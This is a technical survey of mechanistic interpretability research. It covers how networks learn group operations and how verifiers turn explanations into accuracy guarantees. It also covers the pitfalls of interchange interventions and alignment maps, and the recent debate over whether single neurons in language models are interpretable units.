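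A complete cluster has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and all of them share the same a. For any candidate z, five of these neurons can lower its score, one for each of the five cards. If z is the right answer, all five preactivations are zero, so none of these neurons lowers its score. If z is wrong, the five preactivations still add up to zero, because the responses to x and the responses to y each include every value in the list once. But they are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and that neuron lowers the score of z. With the values in the table, the right answer scores 8 and the best wrong answer scores 6, whatever the inputs.

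Cluster size may also explain the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete cluster needs 25 neurons. The other four-dimensional representation needs ten vectors, so its cluster needs 100. The six-dimensional representation, which none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned, would need 400. Wu and colleagues report that this ordering matches how often networks learned each representation, although the match rests on small differences in the middle of the ordering, where networks learned the representations about equally often.

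### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A good explanation of a network should reduce the work needed to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested theirs with compact proofs, a method developed by Jason Gross and colleagues. A program called a verifier receives a network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a minimum accuracy for the network. This minimum must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't invalidate it. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, but it is slow. A verifier could quickly return 0% for every network, which is always a valid minimum but gives no information about the network's accuracy.

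The verifier for ρ-sets first builds an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly, and calculates that network's margin. In the example above, the margin is 8 − 6 = 2 for every pair of inputs, so checking one pair is enough. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. For any pair where the margin is larger than this distance, the real network must also give the right answer. The share of such pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

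An explanation that fits the weights closely gives a tighter guarantee because it keeps the distance small. Identifying a symmetry makes the guarantee faster by reducing the number of cases to check.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and the verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair, and its advantage should grow with the size of the group. The 0.75 seconds does not include finding the ρ-sets, which the researchers did several times for each network, keeping the version with the best guarantee.

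The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. A verifier based on cosets returned 0% for every network. The coset account requires the two responses to cancel at the right times but does not fix how large they are otherwise, so the verifier had to use the worst case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its bound may have been looser than necessary, so this result is only weak evidence against the coset account. The matrix account leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

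### The other 55 networks

All 100 networks were accurate, so a low guarantee means that the explanation did not fit or that the verifier was too conservative. Wu and colleagues found that 45 networks did not fit the ρ-set description. Their reported averages imply that these 45 received guarantees of about 0%, and that the other ten networks with guarantees below 95% did fit the description.

There were two kinds of departure. In some networks, the vector a differed between neurons of the same cluster. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues do not fully understand these networks, but suspect that they approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as modular-addition networks do with a limited number of phases.

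The first kind of departure is compatible with a universality claim limited to well-trained networks. The second is a bigger problem because it may be a different way of combining the same neurons. It is also more common in other groups. In similar experiments, 48% of networks trained on S4 departed from the description, as did 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even shuffles of five cards. Wu and colleagues observed that neurons are more often missing when the ρ-sets are large compared with the group.

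All 100 S5 networks nevertheless had neurons that belonged to a single representation and were constant on cosets. For S5, then, the description of single neurons applies more widely than the description of how they work together. So although the coarser descriptions were the ones that held across seeds and architectures in modular addition, a higher-level description is not always more universal.

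### Polygons and the conjecture for all groups

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group operation will share coset circuits or, more generally, approximate coset circuits. They base this on results for the groups with the least and the most structure. Networks trained on cyclic groups of prime order, which have the least, use approximate cosets. Stander and colleagues found exact cosets in networks trained on permutation groups, which have the most because every finite group is contained in one.

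The ρ-sets suggest why the two cases differ. In C59, the vectors for one frequency are 59 points on a circle, and neighbouring points are nearly interchangeable. The five vectors for S5 are all equally far apart, so there are no neighbours to form an approximate coset.

The argument from the two ends is weak, however, because a result for networks trained on one group may not hold for networks trained on a smaller group inside it. A5 is contained in S5, yet the ρ-set description failed for many more networks trained on A5 than on S5 (although some training settings also differed). The groups in between have to be tested separately, which McCracken and colleagues name as a core limitation of their work.

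The work on addition was first extended to dihedral groups. The group D59 consists of the 59 rotations and 59 reflections that map a regular 59-sided polygon onto itself. Each reflection forms a subgroup with the identity, so D59 has exact cosets of two members, while its rotations behave like the cyclic group C59. A complete cluster of the kind found in S5 would need 59² = 3,481 neurons for one two-dimensional representation, so a network of ordinary size has to approximate it.

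In the 2025 workshop paper *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues found that preactivations in MLPs concentrate on both exact and approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (ICML 2026) extends the result to transformers and describes the algorithm at three levels. Single neurons are active on exact or approximate cosets. Each cluster of neurons corresponds to a Cayley graph, which links group elements one fixed step apart, and narrows the answer to a class of elements. The whole network adds the clusters' results at the logits and needs only a logarithmic number of clusters. This algorithm closely matches the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem for addition. Guarantees like those for S5 would show how many individual dihedral networks fit the description.

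Researchers have since studied two more families of groups. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) covers groups whose members are lists of remainders modulo the same prime, which the network adds position by position. It reports that the neurons are active only on coset structures and that the clusters form tori in four dimensions. For alternating groups, the even shuffles of a given number of cards, a July 2026 abstract listed by Mila, a Canadian AI institute, identifies the clusters as Schreier coset graphs. These are more general than Cayley graphs because their points can be whole cosets instead of single members, so the cluster-level description had to be broadened to cover this family. The abstract describes the result as a step toward a general theory.

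*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also supports the matrix account, proving that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. Its experiments include a group of 21 elements whose three-dimensional representations require complex numbers, a type of representation that Wu and colleagues had examined only in preliminary work. The proof does not establish that the neurons are also constant on cosets.

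Most kinds of group remain untested. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) notes that groups range from the cyclic ones to the "monster", which has about 10⁵³ members, far too many for any such experiment. But some much smaller groups would test the conjecture more severely than those studied so far. The quaternion group has eight members, written ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and every subgroup larger than {1} contains −1. Any coset with more than one member therefore contains −g whenever it contains g, so no combination of such cosets can distinguish i from −i. A network that solved this task could not rely on exact cosets alone. Eight members give only 64 input pairs, probably too few for a network to generalise, but larger groups have the same property. In preliminary work on representations of the quaternion type, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' weight matrices had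 rank four instead of one, so the formulas for S5 do not apply unchanged.

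## How can one test whether a description at a chosen level is true?

Researchers explained the S5 networks with matrices and with cosets, and both explanations fitted the measurements that came with them. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that a description is true. A more demanding test is to change something inside the network and see whether the description predicts what happens. (Compact proofs serve a different purpose, since they measure how far a description helps to guarantee the accuracy of an unaltered network.)

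### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might first compute S = a + b, store the result at some location, and then add c. Correct answers do not establish this, because the network could also start with b + c. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain the interchange intervention, an experiment that moves an intermediate value from one run into another:

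1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It returns 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the location that supposedly stores S. In this run, S = 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that location with the recorded activations.

If the location stores S, the last run adds 9 and 3 and returns 12. Any other answer counts against the hypothesis.

An answer of 12 does not yet confirm that the location stores a + b, because a location that stores b + c would also give 12, from 11 + 1. Each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. Recording from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the two hypotheses, since a location that stores a + b would still give 12, while one that stores b + c would give 15.

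| What the location stores | Answer with values from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with values from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. In larger models, researchers test a sample of the pairs.

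The last row of the table shows why this test is preferable to a probe, a small model trained to read a value from a network's activations. A probe can recover a + b from a location that has no influence on the answer. An interchange intervention at that location reveals the lack of influence, because the answer stays at 6.

### What changes when the level changes

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this kind of experiment. It treats both the network and its description as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. An alignment gives every variable in the description its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's value. Neurons with no counterpart in the description go into a leftover group. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the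 neurons and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the description. The division of neurons into groups specifies where each variable is located in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the two results does not do this by itself.

Real networks seldom match a description perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the description give the same output. If both runs always use the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

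The theory also breaks a change of level into three operations. A researcher can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of one variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate these operations on a network with the same three neurons as the toy network that returns the larger of x and y. They drop h₃ and let the output use x + y directly, then merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable. Finally, they merge that variable's values into two, 1 if x is larger and 0 if y is. The resulting description is that the network checks which number is larger and returns it.

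This description gives the right answer for every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. The inputs 7 and 3 give h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 0, while 10 and 2 give h₁ = 8 and h₂ = 0. The flag is 1 in both cases, so moving the cluster's values from the second run into the first should leave the answer at 7, but the network returns ½(8 + 0 + 10) = 9. The description in terms of the midpoint and the gap predicts 9, because the midpoint is 5 and half of the new gap is 4.

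The first two operations were harmless here, but the third discarded the size of the gap, which the output depends on. A description can therefore become too coarse to be true of the mechanism while remaining correct about every input.

### Several algorithms in one network

Several descriptions can pass the same test, so passing it is not conclusive either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

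The researchers first listed the subnetworks that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then counted the consistent ways to read the neurons in each one as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per subnetwork. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

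These totals overstate the problem for claims about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm a network uses can accept either explanation. Two different algorithms both achieved perfect scores, which is a more serious problem. XOR is also a weak test for catching wrong descriptions, because it has only four possible inputs apart from added noise. When the researchers trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four gates.

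As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment in the second. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

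If one network matches several algorithms, finding the same algorithm in two networks is weak evidence of universality, the claim that different networks work alike. The evidence would be stronger if plausible alternative algorithms matched neither network.

### When the map does the work

So far, each variable has had its own neurons. A network may instead spread it over several. Suppose, for illustration, that the network for a + b + c has two neurons:

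p = S + 2c

q = S − 2c

output = ¾p + ¼q

With the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), swapping p gives an output of 15 and swapping q gives 6. The expected output is 12, so neither neuron stores S. But the average of p and q is exactly S, and half their difference is 2c. If a researcher swaps the average and keeps the difference, p becomes 15, q becomes 3, and the output is 12, as expected.

Researchers call the change of coordinates an alignment map. They usually find it by distributed alignment search, which trains the map so that as many swaps as possible succeed. This training risks finding a map that produces the right answers by itself.

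Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how serious this risk is. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Some set of activations in each layer leads to each possible output.
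- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain the result. Since the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can itself run the algorithm on that input and then select activations that lead the network to the same answer, whether or not the network contains the algorithm.

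The experiments went further than the theorem by also succeeding with networks that cannot solve the task. In indirect object identification, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With non-linear maps, it matched Pythia models perfectly even when the models had random, untrained weights. In a separate task, one algorithm's match stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the non-linear map they used.

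Restricting the map restores some content to the test, but each restriction assumes something about how networks store information.

| Permitted map | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No change of coordinates | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Rotation or other linear map | Each variable has its own directions, which may run across many neurons |
| Any reversible map | Almost nothing, so a match means almost nothing |

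It is hard to use a test of whether a network implements an algorithm to choose the level of description. If the algorithm fails when its variables are matched to individual neurons, the network may not implement it, or may spread its variables over several neurons. Allowing rotations of the activation space removes that ambiguity by assuming that directions are legitimate units. A match then supports the algorithm and the choice of unit together.

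Other safeguards assume less about the unit. Researchers can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the match is just as good there, training did not produce it. They can also test the map on examples unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This check assumes that the network's real mechanism handles new names in the same way as old ones, which would be false if the network had memorised the old ones.

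During training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this intuitively favours linear representations, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally.

### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that requiring the map to be linear does not rule out false matches. It describes a false match that needs only two directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. A linear map can connect these directions even if the network does not.

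Suppose neuron u is −3 when a sentence is about a man and 3 when it is about a woman, but u has no outgoing connections. Neuron v makes the next verb singular when v is negative and plural when v is positive. Since "the man" and "the woman" are both singular, v is −1 for both. A researcher swaps the sum u + v between the two sentences and keeps the difference u − v in each.

| | u | v | u + v | u − v | Verb |
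|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| The woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| The man, with u + v from the woman | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

Although u affects nothing, the researcher's choice of coordinates carried its value over to v, so the swap makes it look as if gender determines the number of the verb.

Sutter and colleagues produced this false rule in a real language model, Pythia-1B. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, adding one linear step on two coordinates. They also proved that rotations alone can produce such matches under stricter conditions.

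A second example involves a rule that someone might seriously propose. In two-digit addition, a model might store whether to carry a 1 into the tens. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1, and for 18 + 11 it is 0. If the model stores the carry, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map for Llama 3.1 8B that passes this test much more often than rotations do.

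They then removed the two directions. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The directions could change the answer, but the model added almost as accurately without them. This test is not decisive, because language models can compensate for missing parts, but the layout of the activations supports the same conclusion. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the tens digit of the answer changed along a perpendicular one.

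An interchange intervention needs ablation as a second test. Swapping in activations from another input shows whether a location can control the output in the predicted way. Ablation, which Nanda and colleagues used on their modular-addition networks, shows whether the network normally depends on that location.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests start from a candidate description. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without knowing what that interpretation is. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

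Researchers can test whether two models share an interpretation by making variants of each model, altering parts that do not contribute to the task. Each variant should have the same interpretation as its original. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other model by this measure.

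Each round of the test makes this comparison once from each side and scores 1 whenever the model's own variant is at least as close. If s is the total score after n rounds, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When the models are indistinguishable, each comparison equals 1 about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. When each model is always closer to its own variants, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

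Sun and Toneva calibrated the measure on a task with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list first and two that count duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity was also high between transformers with the same algorithm, so if the 0.43 average includes those pairs, the average between different sorting algorithms is lower.

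They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The separation was not perfect; for example, Pythia-160M had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 medium.

These results suggest that a small model could stand in for a large one from the same family. But the test itself works at a particular level of abstraction, because it compares activations through linear transformations. No linear transformation turns a wave of frequency 17 into one of frequency 21, so two modular-addition networks with different frequencies would probably get a low score, even if both follow the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The researcher would first have to reorder the inputs, as in remapping, which requires some knowledge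 of the algorithm.

The test also depends on how the circuit was identified. To make variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva needed to know which parts lie outside the circuit, and they took this from previous studies. Researchers who identified different circuits would make different variants.

### Would two analysts reach the same conclusion?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measures how much circuits depend on the researcher's choices. It keeps the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (indirect object identification) fixed and varies seven choices: the method for scoring connections, the method for disabling them, the corrupted text used as a substitute, the measure of success, the threshold for keeping a connection, the prompt wording, and the random seed. Every option comes from published software.

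Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a small circuit mostly in the late layers.

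The median pair of circuits shared just 4% of the connections (edges) found in either circuit. Much of this is because the circuits differ in size, from 10 edges to 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 overlaps with it by only 0.1%. According to Mahale's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%. The median therefore does not show that circuits of similar size share almost no edges.

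Circuit size does not explain all the disagreement. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed on whether the early, middle or late layers were responsible. The figure was 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the discovered circuits do carry some information. Different circuits agreed on which sentences they got right hardly more often than chance would predict, so they were not simply doing the same job with different parts.

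Coarse statements differed less often than fine ones, which suggests that making statements vaguer helps, but two analysts are also more likely to agree by accident when there are fewer possible statements. Two random choices among k statements differ at a rate of at most 1 − 1/k, which is reached when all the statements are equally common.

| Statement | Possible answers | Pairs that differ | Highest possible rate | Share of the highest rate |
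|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: early, middle or late layers | 3 | 0.573 | 0.667 | 86% |
| Medium: also the size of the circuit | 9 | 0.732 | 0.889 | 82% |
| Fine: also the most important part of the input | 12 | 0.768 | 0.917 | 84% |

Relative to this limit, the coarse statements were no more stable than the others. Claims of universality need the same correction. A coarse description has few alternatives, so it will fit some networks by chance, and its fit to many networks is impressive only if it fits more than chance would predict.

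Standardising the procedure would only partly resolve the disagreement. The measure of success was the most influential choice, and fixing it reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. The surviving circuits were also an uneven sample, because one of the four measures supplied 52% of them. The exact rates come from one model and one task, so they may not hold for others.

In Mahale's study, the seed determines which prompts the analyst uses, and changing it had almost no effect. The model was the same throughout, so this result does not show whether circuits are universal, meaning that they recur after retraining.

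### What a certificate of stability covers

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, February 2026) reports a much higher overlap, 0.973. Its method deals with one source of instability, the choice of examples. It deletes examples at random, runs an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the certified circuit only if it appears in nearly all the runs.

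This gives a mathematical guarantee that the circuit will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. The main image experiments use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change to the examples. In the language experiments, which use more examples and delete more of them, it covers up to 59 changes.

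The figure of 0.973 comes from a different experiment, in which Anani and colleagues ran the entire procedure 40 times for each of 100 image classes, with the same examples but new random deletions, and compared the resulting circuits. The high overlap shows that 1,000 runs are enough to average out the randomness of the deletions. It does not conflict with Mahale's 4%, because the analyst's settings stayed the same. The network also stayed the same, so the result does not show how retraining would affect the circuits.

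A stable circuit can still be a poor description of the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% of the images, while certified circuits reached 94%. Anani and colleagues interpret such gains as a sign that their method removes misleading parts. But they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that named that class for every image would score 100%. Even if the gains are genuine, a circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong does not explain the network's errors.

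## Are single neurons useful units in language models?

Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, and researchers can describe them only from a sample of the texts the model might receive. Much of the dispute about neurons in language models concerns which texts to sample and how strong an activation must be before it matters.

### Why researchers left neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem seemed worse in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The neuron could appear to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Linear combinations of neurons produced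 the same illusion.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in an older model and then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the project could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons by its most generous measure. In a study by Anthropic (2023), a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and used features from sparse autoencoders instead.

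Image networks gave similar results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, another early image network. The principal components, which are combinations of neurons, described the network more completely and were easier for people to understand.

These studies established that neurons looked polysemantic. Superposition was one explanation, but neurons can look polysemantic without it. A network with enough neurons for every concept could still store a concept along a direction between two of them, and both neurons would then appear to have mixed meanings. Evidence against superposition therefore does not by itself show that neurons have single meanings.

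### The claim that neurons were clean all along

Cammarata helped to discover the cat-and-car neuron and later joined Goodfire. The October 2026 essay argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread this evidence. The percentages in it refer to "poles", which come from the way current models build their neurons. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them:

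activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With a gate of 3 and an up value of 2, the activation is 5.7. Changing the up value to −2 gives −5.7. With a gate of −3 and an up value of 2, the gate is effectively closed and the activation is only −0.3. A neuron can therefore have a strong positive or a strong negative activation, and Cammarata treats each as a pole with its own meaning.

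In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign, so if the exceptions were scattered at random, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could be different.

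Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns during training, each extending from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, similarly explains the cat-and-car neuron by a V shape that both inputs contain.

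The case against superposition comes mainly from InceptionV1. When Cammarata first studied the network, almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret. After retraining it with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also compared versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron that covers many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would fold more unrelated concepts together.

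The number of subjects a neuron responds to depends on which activations are counted. One neuron in the language model responds strongly to text about the *Titanic* and weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata considers these related, but a stricter reader could count three subjects. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. The essay presents such figures as a rough indication and places more weight on why things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but the rise from 1.7% to 90% is then not a measurement of progress, because the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions of success.

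### Removing weak activations and tracing strong ones

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports the experiments in more detail. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token.

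The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this increase would typically lower the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 6%.

This result bears on the objection about weak activations. If the *Titanic* neuron's faint response to steam engines hardly affects the model, a description of the neuron can leave it out without losing much. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small average rise could hide a larger one on a rare task. The experiment also shows only which activations matter to the model, not whether they mean anything to a person.

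To find out what the strong activations do, the researchers traced which earlier parts of the model drove a neuron in a given case and which later parts used its output. They called each trace a subcircuit, grouped each neuron's subcircuits by similarity, and called each group a "mode". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. One exception had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

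A procedure that summarises and groups can make almost anything look orderly, so it needs a control. Random directions in activation space are a good one, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that combinations of neurons can also look meaningful. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the apparent order would come from the method. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among the baselines in this part of their study.

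They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire, meaning become strongly active, in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text makes this test easy, because a passage about the *Titanic* is much simpler to tell from a recipe than from a passage about another shipwreck. The judge would also produce many false positives for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it will flag about 50 passages wrongly for each one it flags correctly.

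In the more demanding simulation test, the researchers disabled a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. If disabling a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and a perfect simulation could undo 8 of them, the guessed activations would undo just under 6.

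Finally, agents used the descriptions to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the best of the three answers to Bolukbasi's objection, because a description that only summarised the corpus would be unlikely to lead to such texts. However, the test only checks whether a description identifies one kind of text that strongly activates the neuron. If a neuron responded to both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that mentioned only Colorado would still pass.

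### What a neuron contributes

The 2023 descriptions covered the inputs that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at the effects of a neuron firing. They did the study in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it two weeks after Tigges and colleagues published theirs.

A transformer keeps a running list of values for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. As Shone and Dunlap explain in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so the context can change only the vector's size and sign. They report that these vectors can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

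Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to put the vector into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output value would change if each input value changed slightly. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text, which gives one linear map per layer from the residual stream to the concepts that the model represents there. They add that some positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, and they propose a version that discards the worst ones. A strange readout from the original lens may therefore come from a fault in the lens rather than from the neuron.

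One neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined, in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Part of the reason may be that the gate is open only for this neuron's negative activations, so the neuron contributes the reverse of its vector.

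In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The vector a neuron adds has a fixed direction, so the neuron cannot add one concept about software and a different one about the Bible unless it changes sign. Their finding shows that these vectors are seldom mixtures, but a neuron could still serve different purposes in different situations.

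They also tested an older objection that the code changes from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

### One neuron, several verdicts

The three studies agree that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, but they do not count the same thing.

| Study | Evidence | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|
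| Cammarata | Texts that activate each pole | A job, including related offshoots |
| Tigges and colleagues | What drives the neuron and what uses its output | A group of similar subcircuits |
| Shone and Dunlap | The vector that the neuron adds | A concept in the J-lens readout |

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement in this literature comes from different definitions of "monosemantic". A unit might count as monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role or cannot be split further, and it can meet one of these criteria but fail another.

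The "John" neuron, for example, responds to a password cracker and a Gospel, which are a coherent set of inputs only if having "John" as the next word is enough to make them one. Its output can be described in one word, but it plays a single causal role only if later layers use "John" in the same way in both cases. A researcher in 2023 who looked only at the inputs would have called this neuron polysemantic, but Shone and Dunlap do not, because they look at the output.

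The new results are still some evidence that single neurons are useful units. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, changing the criterion would not have made them look useful, and the simulation test in particular could have failed. But "90%", "mostly one mode" and "1% or fewer" measure different things, so their agreement is weaker support than three measurements of the same thing would be.

### Size, routing and the choice of text

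Tigges and colleagues ran the sparsity experiment on one model. The most detailed criticism so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeats it on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and measures how many neurons each model has to keep per token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
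| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
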